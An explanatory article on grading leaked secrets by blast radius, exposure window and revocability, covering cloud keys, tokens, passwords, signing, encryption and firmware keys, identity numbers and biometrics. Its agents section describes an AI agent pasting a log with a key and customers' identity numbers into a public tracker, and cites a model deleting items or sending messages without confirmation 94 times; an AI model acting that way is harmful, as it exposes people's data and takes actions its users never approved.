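# Grading Leaked Secrets by Blast Radius and Revocability

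## Leaked secrets and what can be undone

Organisations try to keep two broad kinds of information secret: passwords and keys that open computer systems, and private facts about customers, patients or staff. When either kind leaks, a security team usually grades the leak, and the grade determines who gets woken up and what the company tells the people affected. Grading is difficult because leaks differ so much in what anyone can do about them afterwards. An engineer can make a leaked API key (a string that one program presents to another to gain access) useless within minutes, but nobody can do that for a medical record or a fingerprint.

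Leaks of keys and passwords are common. The code-hosting company GitHub detected more than 39 million of them on its own site in 2024, according to GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* (2025).

### Terms

A secret is information whose value or safety depends on who does not have it. Database passwords and HIV test results both fit this definition. Software companies mostly use the word only for credentials. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks*, for example, defines secrets as credentials that grant access to sensitive systems and data. The broader definition is better for grading leaks because a single log file or database dump often contains both credentials and sensitive personal information.

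A credential is a secret that grants access or proves identity to a system, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private encryption key. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word more narrowly. Its *Glossary* for digital identity defines a credential as the record that ties a person's identity to whatever they log in with, and calls the values that prove the identity "authentication secrets". NIST divides these into short-term secrets, which are useful to an attacker for a limited period, and long-term secrets, which allow impersonation until somebody resets them by hand.

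A secret has leaked when it is disclosed to someone not authorised to have it, whether or not that person uses it. *Manage leaked secrets*, a guide from HashiCorp, which sells software for storing credentials, defines a leak slightly more broadly, as a secret appearing anywhere its owner never meant it to be. In practice the two definitions tend to cover the same cases, because the owner of a public page can rarely prove that no stranger read it.

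Revocation means making a system stop accepting a credential. Rotation means issuing a new credential and revoking the old one, though usage varies. NHIMG's *Credential Revocation*, an industry glossary entry, uses rotation to mean only issuing the replacement, and a team that did only that would leave the leaked key working. Revocability is a more general property and comes in degrees. It describes how much of a leaked secret's usefulness to someone with a copy can be removed, how quickly, and by whom.

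Three further terms describe the damage.

- The blast radius of a leaked secret is everything its holder can read, change or reach, including through further secrets found on the way. It can extend well past the owner's own systems. With a stolen package-registry token, to take one of GitHub's examples, an attacker can publish a malicious version of a program to everyone who installs it.
- The exposure window is the time from the moment unauthorised people could obtain the secret until the secret stopped working. For a secret that nobody can revoke, the window has no end.
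- Residual harm is the harm that remains possible after every available revocation. If an intruder used a key to download a customer database before the owner revoked it, the residual harm is whatever the intruder can still do with the database.

### Restoring a system and restoring secrecy

Suppose an employee deletes a file by mistake and an administrator restores it from last night's backup. The file has the same contents as before, and nothing outside the company has changed, so the undo is about as complete as it can be.

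*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that classifies AI agents' actions by how far they can be undone, sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that acted must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An employee who can restore a file directly from a backup meets all three requirements. One who has to ask an administrator doesn't meet the second, even though the file is still restored.

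Waghmare and Sufi also tested the simple case. They let an agent edit a text file and then restored the file from a saved copy. When nobody else had changed the file in between, the original contents returned in all four variants. When a colleague had made a later edit, restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work, again in all four. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's, provided the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Four variants of one small file are a limited sample, but they show the kind of problem that arises in file recovery and that good backups and careful merging can reduce.

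Someone who publishes a post containing a password can delete the post, and the site will look exactly as it did before. The first two requirements hold. The third fails as soon as one stranger has loaded the page, and no operation on the site can make it hold again. Similarly, if an intruder has copied a database, a rollback puts the right values back in the tables but leaves the intruder's copy where it is. A restore command works only on the machines of whoever runs it, so it can't make information secret again once other people have it.

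*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory between sessions, also distinguishes reverting a fact stored inside a system from undoing an effect that has already taken place outside it. It concludes that no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible effect.

On real platforms, secrets get copied even when nobody means harm. Credentials committed to a code repository spread to forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), backups and the logs of automated builds, and search engines and specialised scanning services index the public ones, as GitHub warns. Truffle Security, which looks for leaked credentials, showed that code committed to a fork on GitHub stayed accessible after the owner had deleted the fork. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that an owner can rewrite the repository's history and ask an administrator to clear cached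 pages, but cannot remove anything from the clones on other people's computers. Cleaning up can even point people to the secret, because a user with an older clone will notice that the two histories no longer match and can compare them to find exactly what the owner removed.

A leaked credential can be made useless even though copies of it survive, because the system that accepted it can stop doing so. GitHub advises owners to revoke or rotate the credential first, after which it no longer gives access, and adds that rewriting the history may then not be worth the work. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* also puts rotation first, but still recommends purging the history afterwards. These steps may not undo all the effects of the leak, since an intruder may have used the credential while it worked. A leaked diagnosis has no such remedy, because there is no system that could stop accepting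 it.

### What a severity rating mixes together

Most incident procedures record how serious a leak is in a "severity" field, which ends up covering at least three things: how large the harm could be, how likely it is, and how soon someone should act.

The amount of harm a leaked secret could do doesn't determine how likely that harm is. A key to a full customer database might sit for one minute on a page that hardly anyone visits, which makes the possible harm great but improbable. If a key to an empty test server sits for a week in a popular repository, the harm is nearly certain but trivial. A single number could make these two leaks look alike. The usual standard for scoring software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from the incident-response association FIRST. A section heading in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity,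 not risk. Risk, in this usage, also takes likelihood into account.

Urgency depends on how much acting quickly would change. Someone can use a leaked key until it is revoked, so revoking it comes first. A leaked list of diagnoses may do more harm over more years, but once the page is down, there is less to gain from acting quickly.

The software company GitLab tries to keep these matters apart. Its *Security Incident Severity and Priority Matrix* has one label for an incident's actual or potential impact and another for the timing of the response. After the first examination, severity stays at the highest level assessed unless that assessment proves wrong, while priority can change as events develop. For example, the discovery of an access token that staff have already revoked and investigated gets a low priority. But the definition of critical severity still combines size, probability and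 urgency, because it includes incidents in which severe impact on production data is "likely" unless someone acts immediately.

Tools that look for leaked credentials have run into the same problem. GitLab's *Secret Detection Severity Scoring system*, an undated proposal, criticizes the company's scanner for giving every finding the top grade, presumably because every leaked credential seemed urgent. A cloud credential in a public repository therefore ranked no higher than a possible password in a web address, and users could not sort their alerts. The proposal suggested grading each finding by its expected impact, the chance that it was a real credential, and whether a partner company was already protecting the account. This would have spread the grades out, but each grade would still have combined several factors. *Prioritize incidents*, the manual for GitGuardian's competing product, describes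 "severity rules" that set a priority level based on the type of secret and whether it still works.

A blended grade is good enough for deciding which alert to open first. It is much less useful for working out what a leak did, because a low grade could mean that the harm is small, unlikely, or already dealt with. Below, "severity" means only the size of the harm a leak can cause.

### Agents that can leak

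A tool-calling agent is a program that uses a language model to act through other software. The model writes a request that names a tool, such as "send email" or "create issue", and fills in the details. The surrounding program runs the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. Such an agent can delete data, make payments or publish content without a person present, so developers label its possible actions by how much harm they can do and whether anyone can undo them. Developers can use these labels to make the program pause for approval before certain actions, train the model to request approval first, and count how often it fails to do so in tests.

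Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, use labels for both training and testing. They sort tools into four classes, from those that touch nothing to those they call destructive. Their checker replays an agent's calls and flags every destructive call the user had not confirmed. On one set of test tasks, it found that the model they started from had deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. They count sending an email as destructive. Sending only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients have read it, so the distinction between state and secrecy applies here too.

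Other labelling schemes also combine severity with reversibility, as incident response does. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grades 6,108 tools on a single scale from one to five. Level three covers both access to sensitive data and lasting changes to stored data, and level four covers both irreversible actions and system-wide permissions. Three AI systems proposed the grades, and the researchers settled the larger disagreements among them. A human expert then graded 150 of the tools without seeing the results and matched them exactly 60% of the time. The expert's larger disagreements with the results mostly concerned tools with loosely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert graded more strictly. Under the scoring instructions in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026),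 an evaluator should lower either the likelihood or the severity of a bad outcome if the user can mitigate it, so reversibility becomes part of whichever score the evaluator picks. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity, reasoning that an action can do serious harm even when someone can later make up for it.

### The issue-tracker example

People who report a program's faults on public issue trackers paste in logs, error messages and failed commands to show what went wrong. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) reproduces a public report in which someone shared an API key this way. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) worked with 54,148 strings from GitHub issue reports that looked like possible credentials, of which 5,881 were real. The reports came from a keyword search, so this figure is a poor guide to how common such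 leaks are overall. They also asked 50 software workers to submit issue reports and look out for secrets in them, and 66% still submitted secrets they had missed when checking by eye.

Suppose an agent working for a company runs into a bug. It writes a report and pastes the relevant log into a public issue tracker. The log contains a key to the company's cloud storage, the names and national identity numbers of 40 customers, and one face template, the set of numbers a face-recognition system computes from a picture of someone's face and compares with later pictures. An employee notices and deletes the post after 20 minutes, and the company revokes the key after 45.

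The key's exposure window is 45 minutes, not 20, because anyone who copied it while the post was up had at least another 25 minutes to use it before it was revoked. The identity numbers and face template in a stranger's copy of the log still belong to the same people, and neither deleting the post nor revoking the key changed that.

Did the agent cause one leak with one grade, or three leaks with different grades? On a form with one severity field, the company would record a single event, and the revocation at minute 45 would appear to end it. The company could instead record the three items separately, each with its own blast radius, exposure window and residual harm.

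## What revocation stops for keys, tokens and passwords

In the issue-tracker example, the company revoked its cloud storage key 45 minutes after the agent posted it, and the exposure window closed then only on the assumption that the key stopped working immediately. Some credentials do stop working within seconds of being revoked, but others keep working for minutes or hours, and a few can't practically be revoked at all. Calling them all "rotatable" hides these differences, along with differences in who can revoke a credential and what a thief still has afterwards.

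### Short-lived access tokens

When a person or program signs in to an online service, the service often issues an access token, a string that is sent with each later request in place of the password. Many tokens expire quickly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, issues temporary credentials that last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer chooses.

Expiry works even when nobody has noticed the theft, whereas revocation depends on someone noticing it. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft revision of NIST's guidance on cryptographic keys, Barker and Barker (2025) call an undetected compromise the worst kind.

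An owner who notices a leak may not want to wait an hour for temporary credentials to expire. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke them early. But AWS checks a credential's permissions every time someone uses it, so the owner can remove those permissions instead. The credential stays valid but no longer gives the thief access to anything.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to block every credential issued for a role before a chosen time. A role is a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on. The thief loses access, but so does everyone else with a current session in that role, and some of them may lose unsaved work.

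The thief keeps any data already downloaded. A refresh token is a longer-lived string that a program exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who also stole one can keep replacing expired access tokens until someone revokes it.

### API keys checked at a central server

Many API keys have no expiry date, so they work until somebody deletes them, which often never happens. Researchers rechecked 10,616 leaked pairs of AWS keys on 10 August 2026 and found that 88% still worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active*.

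When a provider receives an API key, it checks the key against its records of valid keys. The owner revokes the key by deleting it from those records. But a large provider keeps copies of the records on servers around the world, and the copies take time to update. In the meantime, a thief who keeps sending requests will sometimes reach a server that still accepts the key.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured this delay for the security company Aikido in 2026. In each of ten trials, Leon's team created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys worked for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. When the team repeated the test from three regions, requests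 from Asia failed sooner than those from the US and Europe, for reasons the team could not determine from outside.

Ten trials are too few to establish the longest possible delay, and a real attacker could send requests faster than the team did. But the trials still contradict Google's deletion dialog, which states that a deleted key can no longer be used. Google closed the report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem. The owner cannot speed up the process or confirm that it has finished, so Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google key as a 30-minute operation and watching for unexpected use during that time.

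Google's size doesn't fully explain the delay. The same team found that deleting a service account key, which programs use to identify themselves to Google's cloud, took effect in about five seconds. Deleting a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models took effect in about a minute. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* reports a delay of about four seconds at AWS, which was long enough for someone to create new credentials with a deleted key.

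Removing permissions instead of deleting the key also takes time to work. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes effect in two minutes, but it can take seven minutes or longer.

If the key in the issue-tracker example had been one of the slow Google keys, it could have kept working until about minute 68 despite being revoked at minute 45. The thief would also keep whatever they had copied by then and any new credentials they had created.

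### Signed tokens that servers accept without asking

Looking up every credential centrally takes time and computing power, so many systems use signed tokens instead. The login service records in the token who the user is, what they may do and when the token expires, then signs it with a private key. Any server can check the signature with the matching public key and read the permissions from the token. The server doesn't need to contact the login service, so it gets no notice when an administrator closes the account.

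In Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, an administrator who suspects an attack can disable the account and revoke the user's sessions. Revoking the sessions cancels the refresh tokens, but an access token the attacker already has can work for up to 90 more minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the blog of the security firm ERNW.

Engineers have tried or proposed several remedies:

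- Shorter lifetimes force programs to fetch new tokens more often. Microsoft experimented with this and found that it made services less reliable without removing the risk.
- Servers could ask the login service about each token. Microsoft considers an extra network request for every call too expensive, and it would give up the main advantage of signed tokens.
- The login service could publish a list of revoked tokens for other servers to download. A proposed internet standard for this expired before anyone adopted it.

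Microsoft instead has Entra ID notify other services of important events, such as a password reset or account closure, so that they can reject tokens that have not yet expired. This is called continuous access evaluation, and Microsoft warns that a notice may not take effect for up to 15 minutes.

Insinuator measured how long four Microsoft services actually took to reject a token after eight kinds of event, testing each combination three times. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Results for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data across Microsoft's services, ranged from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Rules that limit access to certain network locations took effect at once in every test. So few measurements give only a rough idea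 of typical delays, as Insinuator acknowledges, but all the measured delays were much shorter than 90 minutes.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the ERNW team could inspect, only 33 supported the notices. Even at those services, a token responds to notices only if the program requested that kind of token, and Microsoft's own programs regularly didn't. Microsoft has since extended the method to software identities. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 Microsoft post on revoking their tokens early.

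Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours in exchange for faster revocation. It maintains that this doesn't weaken security because events now end access, but that is true only if an event occurs. If nobody notices the theft, there may be no password reset or account closure, and the thief could have access for 28 hours, compared with at most 90 minutes with an ordinary token. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued the longer-lived tokens, and an administrator can restore the shorter lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

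### Passwords

Changing or resetting a password stops anyone from signing in with the old one, but a thief who has already signed in may have a token that still works. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, access could continue for up to an hour after a password change until Microsoft (2025) added event notices. Anyone resetting a stolen password should therefore also end existing sessions.

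A password may also work on other sites because its owner reused it, whereas an API key works only for one account with the provider that generated it. If someone uses the same password for a shop and their email, a leak exposes both accounts, but the shop can reset the password only on its own site. The shop usually doesn't know which other sites are affected. Attackers exploit this reuse through credential stuffing, in which they automatically try leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords on many sites.

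A site can quickly revoke a leaked password for its own accounts, but only the user can change it on other sites, and they have to remember everywhere they used it. Small variations don't help much, because a thief who knows last year's password can guess that this year's differs by one digit. A user with a separate random password for each site avoids this problem, and a leaked password is then much like a leaked API key.

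### Signing keys

A thief uses a stolen token or password to get into a system. Someone who steals a private signing key can produce documents, programs or messages that appear to come from the key's owner. The owner can immediately stop using the key and announce that it is no longer valid, usually by having its certificate revoked. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain person or organisation, and the authority that issued it can publish a list of those it has withdrawn. Revocation takes effect only for people whose software checks the list.

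It also creates a problem for everything the owner signed before the theft. If recipients reject all signatures made with the key, they lose the genuine ones too, but if they accept those dated before the theft, the thief can backdate a forgery. Barker and Barker conclude that once a signing key is disclosed, all data signed with it is suspect.

Some older signatures can still be trusted if there is independent evidence of their date. In an example from the draft, a recipient gets a message on day 1 and later learns that the signing key was compromised on day 15. The recipient can still trust the message if they had it the whole time. Convincing anyone else is harder, because the recipient might have obtained the key and altered the message. A trusted timestamp is better evidence, because a separate service signs a fingerprint of the document together with the time, and the thief can't backdate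 a forgery without that service's key as well.

The damage is greatest when the key belongs to an authority that issues certificates. A thief can use it to forge both certificates and revocation lists, which undermines revocation as a way to contain the leak. If the authority is a root, one whose key other systems trust without further proof, everyone who relies on it must install a replacement. Barker and Barker note that this usually involves expensive physical procedures.

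### Encryption keys and forward secrecy

Revocation gives the least protection to data that is already encrypted. Barker and Barker write that if an encryption key leaks, an unauthorised person could read everything encrypted with it, past or future. The owner can switch to a new key and re-encrypt the stored files, which protects new data and the owner's own copies. But a thief who has a copy of the old ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data) can still decrypt it with the old key, because decryption doesn't go through a server that could block it.

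A thief needs both the ciphertext and the key to do harm, and can obtain them in either order. Someone might record a company's encrypted traffic for years and steal the key later. A company that discovers a leaked encryption key therefore has to ask who could have copied the ciphertext at any time since it first used the key, which may have been long before the leak.

Since the owner can do so little after a leak, most of the protection has to come beforehand. The NIST draft recommends limiting how long each key is in use and how much it protects, for example by giving each person's data a separate key. If a company changes its key every month and destroys old keys when it no longer needs them, a single leaked key would expose one month of records, instead of the twelve months exposed by a key used all year. The draft also allows an owner to keep using a compromised key, under controlled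 conditions, to decrypt existing data or check old signatures, but never to protect anything new.

Forward secrecy is a stronger design for data sent over a network. It prevents someone who steals a long-term key from using it to read conversations recorded earlier. Without it, a web browser would choose a temporary session key, encrypt it with the server's long-term public key and send it to the server. Anyone who had recorded the exchange and later stole the server's private key could recover the session key and decrypt the whole conversation.

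With forward secrecy, the session key never crosses the network, even in encrypted form. In the classic method, known as Diffie–Hellman, the exchange works as follows:

1. The browser and the server agree on a large prime number *p* and another number *g*, neither of which is secret.
2. The browser picks a random secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The server picks a random secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*.
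3. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Both arrive at *g^(ab)* mod *p*, from which they compute the session key.
4. The server uses its long-term key only to sign its part of the exchange, so that the browser knows it is talking to the right server.
5. After the conversation, both sides delete *a*, *b* and the session key.

An eavesdropper sees *g^a* mod *p* and *g^b* mod *p*, but for well-chosen numbers nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared result from these on an ordinary computer. Stealing the long-term key later doesn't help, because that key was used only to sign. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that protects web traffic, dropped the older method of sending the session key encrypted with the server's long-term key.

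Even with forward secrecy, a thief with the long-term key can impersonate the server in new conversations until browsers stop accepting the key. Forward secrecy also fails if either side keeps the temporary secrets, and it can't protect stored files, because their owner has to keep a key to read them. Finally, it depends on the underlying mathematical problems staying hard to solve. Barker and Barker warn that a quantum computer could break the older public-key methods, including Diffie–Hellman, so an attacker might one day read recorded traffic without stealing any key.

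### Keys fixed in hardware

Some keys are hard to replace because a chip checks them. When a computer starts, it first runs its firmware, the built-in software that loads the operating system. Malicious firmware can bypass almost any protection that runs later, so Intel's Boot Guard feature checks the firmware's signature before running it. The computer's manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key and permanently burns a fingerprint of the matching public key into the hardware. After that, neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can substitute another key.

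In April 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message attacked the computer maker MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the files included four private Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. Anyone with the right Boot Guard key can sign firmware that the affected machines will accept as genuine, but they still need a way to write it onto a machine.

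MSI could not revoke these keys the way a cloud customer deletes an API key. Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware security company Binarly, later searched their collection of firmware for leaked Boot Guard keys. The share of firmware using such keys peaked around 2023, when the MSI keys and those from an earlier leak affecting Lenovo and other manufacturers were in circulation, but they still found leaked keys in firmware released in 2025. They attribute this to the fingerprint in the hardware, which is hard to update once set. Even a security update for an old machine must pass the check against the original fingerprint.

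In 2025, Binarly found two newly leaked private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package for Clevo devices, and then found 15 Gigabyte firmware images that used them.

PKfail, a second case from the same field, shows how much depends on where the trusted key is stored. Secure Boot, another check during startup, relies on a master key called the Platform Key. Some manufacturers shipped computers with a test key from the firmware company AMI, even though its label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one such key leaked publicly in 2023, and Binarly found the key still in use in recently released business devices. About 10% of the firmware Binarly investigated had an untrusted Platform Key.

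Unlike the Boot Guard fingerprint, the Platform Key is stored in memory that software can change. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advises owners to install updated firmware and points them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key. Repair was gradual. In September 2024, about two months after the disclosure, Binarly (2024) reported untrusted keys in 791 of the 10,095 firmware images that people had uploaded to its checking service. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani saw a sharp fall in affected devices and found none among those released that year. These findings are stronger evidence about new computers than old ones, because each existing machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update.

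The owner of a computer with a leaked Boot Guard key cannot install an equivalent update. In this respect the key resembles a fingerprint or an identity number, although the owner can buy another computer.

### From seconds to never

The table shows the range. The times are measurements or providers' own figures for particular services, so other systems may be faster or slower.

| Credential | Who can revoke it, and how quickly | What a thief keeps |
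|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access token | The account owner can remove its permissions, at AWS in about 4 seconds. Otherwise it expires, at AWS after 1 to 12 hours | Data already copied, and the ability to get new tokens if the thief also has a working refresh token |
| API key checked centrally | The account owner, in about 4 seconds at AWS and 8 to 23 minutes for the slow Google keys | Data already copied, and any new credentials created while the key worked |
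| Signed token checked locally | An administrator, usually within 5 minutes where the service receives notices. Otherwise it works until it expires, up to 90 minutes later at Microsoft | Data already copied |
| Password | The user or the site, but existing sessions may last up to an hour or more. Only the user can change it at other sites | Data already copied, and access to any other site where the user has the same password |
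| Signing key | The owner or the certificate authority, as soon as each recipient's software checks for revocation | Forgeries that some recipients still accept. Older genuine signatures also become doubtful |
| Encryption key | The owner can stop using it at once, which protects only new data and re-encrypted copies | The ability to read any ciphertext already copied, unless forward secrecy protected it |
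| Replaceable firmware key | The manufacturer and each computer's owner, over months or years | The ability to attack machines that nobody has updated |
| Key fixed in hardware | Nobody, in practice | The ability to sign firmware for affected machines for as long as they are in use |

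## Personal data and biometrics that cannot be reissued

A leaked diagnosis, unlike a leaked key, can be used without any system accepting it. If an employer or a blackmailer learns that a woman has epilepsy, they can act on it because it is true, and it stays true whatever the hospital does to its records. The hospital recorded the diagnosis but did not issue it the way a bank issues a card, so it has nothing to cancel.

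A useful test of whether a leaked secret can be revoked is whether someone with a copy has to get past a check that another party controls. A thief with a card number needs a bank to approve the payment, but someone who learns a diagnosis can repeat it without anyone's approval. This test is more useful than separating credentials from personal data, because MSI's leaked Boot Guard keys are credentials that can't be revoked, and several kinds of personal data can be.

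### Card numbers, phone numbers and addresses

A payment card number is personal data, but banks treat it much like an API key. When a card number leaks, the bank blocks it so the thief can't make new payments, and sends the customer a card with a different number. The account and its history carry over because the bank's records link them to the customer. The customer mainly has to update subscriptions.

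A phone company can quickly replace a leaked number, which stops unwanted calls, but the customer then has to tell every friend, bank and website that uses the old one. The company may later give the old number to another subscriber, who could receive login codes from any site the customer forgot to update.

A person can change a leaked home address only by moving. Few people would move because a shop leaked its customer list, but someone hiding from a violent former partner might have no other remedy, and moving helps only while the new address stays secret. In all these cases somebody can make the leaked information less useful, but the work falls increasingly on the person it describes, who usually had no part in the leak.

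### National identity numbers

The US Social Security number was created to record earnings and benefits. Banks and credit agencies now also use it to find a person's records and, often, as evidence that a caller is that person. The number works as proof only if few organisations know it, but using it as an identifier requires sharing it with many.

The government can replace a Social Security number but seldom does. According to the Social Security Administration's leaflet *Identity Theft and Your Social Security Number*, the agency may assign a new number if someone is still misusing the old one after the victim has tried everything else. A person whose card was stolen can't get a new number without evidence that someone is using the old one. AARP's *Is it possible to get a new Social Security number?* explains that exposure in a data breach isn't enough either, though people in danger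 from domestic violence can qualify.

An engineer who finds an API key in a public repository would revoke it before anyone misused it, but the American rule for replacing a Social Security number requires misuse first. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Social Security Child Protection Act of 2018* (2018), applicants at the time had to show that someone had misused the number and that the misuse had harmed them, generally within the previous two years. The committee wanted an exception for children under 14 whose cards were stolen in the post. A thief can use a child's number for years before anyone notices, because children don't apply for loans. Replacing a child's number also causes less trouble than replacing an adult's, because a child has few records under the old one.

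That bill did not become law, and the committee backed a similar one in 2025. The House Ways and Means Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025) contrasts immediate replacement with "waiting to see if any harm comes". The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) passed the new bill on 1 December. It would cover loss as well as theft, but only while the card is in transit to the child. It would not help a child whose number leaked from a school database.

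Even applicants who get a new Social Security number remain linked to the old one. The Social Security Administration's *SSN Type Definitions* (2011), part of its staff manual, requires staff to cross-reference every new number to the original. Without that link, the agency could lose track of past earnings or pay the same person twice. The agency's *Disability Claim or Appeal Filed Under a New Social Security Number (SSN)* (2023) instructs staff to move certain appeals to a paper folder and note the claimant's former name and number inside.

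After a person gets a new Social Security number, tax offices, motor vehicle departments and banks still hold records under the old one. Credit agencies also match people by name and address, so a person who changes only the number may find the thief's unpaid debts attached to the new one. If the agencies fail to make the match, the person has no credit history and may struggle to borrow. The Social Security Administration warns applicants about both outcomes. The thief can also keep using the old number, because the Administration can't make every bank refuse it.

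South Korea's rules are closer to the engineer's approach. Every Korean has a 13-digit resident registration number, and until 2017 nobody could change it on the grounds that it had leaked. In December 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that refusing changes regardless of the damage from a leak violated people's rights, according to the news report *Court allows changes to national IDs*. The amended *Resident Registration Act* (2016) lets people apply for a new number if a leak has harmed their safety, health or property, or is likely to. A committee of up to 11 members decides, and at least half of them must come from outside the civil service. It can refuse anyone who wants to hide a criminal record or escape a legal obligation. To enforce that, the state presumably has to keep a record linking old numbers to new ones.

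The committee originally had six months to decide. The limit fell to 90 days in 2022 and later to 45 days for urgent cases such as stalking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Begins Full Implementation*. Both limits are far longer than the 23 minutes the slowest Google key took. The committee approves most of the cases it reviews, including 817 of 983 in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Resident Registration Change Applications*. But few of the country's more than 50 million people apply. Asia Business Daily's *Identity Theft Leads to Changing Even ○○○○○○* reports 9,318 requests between June 2017 and August 2024, about three quarters of them over financial losses.

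As of August 2026, successful applicants had to visit every financial institution where they held an account to report the change, according to The Korea Times' *Name, resident number changes to automatically apply at all financial institutions* (2026). Officials plan to have the institutions share the changes automatically, which would save people the visits but would also connect the old number to the new one in more places.

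Banks could reduce the harm from old leaks without replacing anyone's number if they stopped accepting knowledge of the number as evidence of identity. A stolen number would then no longer help a thief open an account. It would still link records about the same person, which is a smaller harm.

### Facts that nobody can change

A medical history remains sensitive even after the person recovers. Someone who was admitted to a psychiatric hospital at 19 can still lose a job at 40 because the record leaked.

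Private messages are just as permanent, although the author may be able to cast doubt on them. Many email providers sign outgoing messages so that recipients can detect forgeries. Someone who steals a mailbox can use the same signatures to prove that embarrassing emails are genuine. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed that Google publish its signing keys once they were out of use. Anyone could then forge an old signature, so the signatures would no longer prove that old emails were genuine. The thief would still have the text, though, and readers who find it plausible may not ask for proof.

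Unlike a diagnosis, genetic data also describes a person's relatives, because a parent and child share half their DNA and full siblings share about half on average. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, usually develops in anyone who inherits one faulty copy of a particular gene. A leaked file showing that a woman has the faulty copy also reveals that each of her children has a 50% chance of having it. If a man's mother died of the disease and his daughter's positive test is exposed, the leak reveals that he almost certainly has the faulty copy too, even if he had decided never to find out.

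A leak of one person's genetic data can expose relatives who have never used a testing service, and it can spread faster when relatives use the same one. In 2023, attackers used passwords stolen from other sites to get into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe. They then collected profile information on about 5.5 million people through a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives. The company could reset the passwords, but it couldn't change the family relationships that the leak exposed.

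Ordinary documents can expose relatives too. In South Korea, criminals leaked a sex-crime victim's registration certificate that listed her parents, and the committee gave both parents new resident registration numbers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years Since Resident Registration Number Change Implemented*.

### Information that ages

Some private information becomes harmless over time without anyone revoking it. A leaked hotel booking can help a burglar or stalker this week but is of little use to either next year. Advance knowledge of a company's results is valuable to a trader only until the company announces them, and the company can remove the thief's advantage by announcing them early. This is close to revocation, but it works only for secrets the owner meant to publish eventually.

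A date of birth, a genetic sequence and a diagnosis of a lifelong condition don't go out of date, although a person may stop caring who knows about the diagnosis. Some information becomes more dangerous over time. Teenage messages that interested nobody can damage their author in an election campaign 20 years later, and a DNA file reveals more as researchers connect more genes to diseases. A formula for grading breaches, or a benchmark for agents, would miss these changes if it gave each type of data one fixed weight.

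### From a face to a template and back

The two main forms of biometric data are the raw image (the photograph or fingerprint scan) and the template that a recognition system computes from it.

For faces, a neural network usually turns the image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. At enrolment the system stores one embedding, *x*. At login it computes another, *y*, from a new picture and measures how close the two are, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

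cos θ = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

If the result is above a chosen threshold, the system accepts the person.

Websites protect stored passwords by hashing them, which means running them through a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Hashing doesn't work for faces because two pictures of the same face, unlike two entries of the same password, always differ slightly, and a good hash turns a slight difference into a completely different result. Many systems have therefore stored face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the pictures, in a form they can compare directly, on the assumption that the numbers reveal little about the face.

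*DiffMI* (2025) disputes that assumption by presenting a method for reversing embeddings. An attacker can produce a face with an image generator, then adjust it until its embedding is close to the stolen one. The result doesn't have to match the person in every detail if the attacker only needs to fool the recognition system. Fingerprint templates have the same weakness. They usually record the points where ridges end or split, and Cappelli and colleagues showed in 2007 that they could rebuild a convincing fingerprint image from those points.

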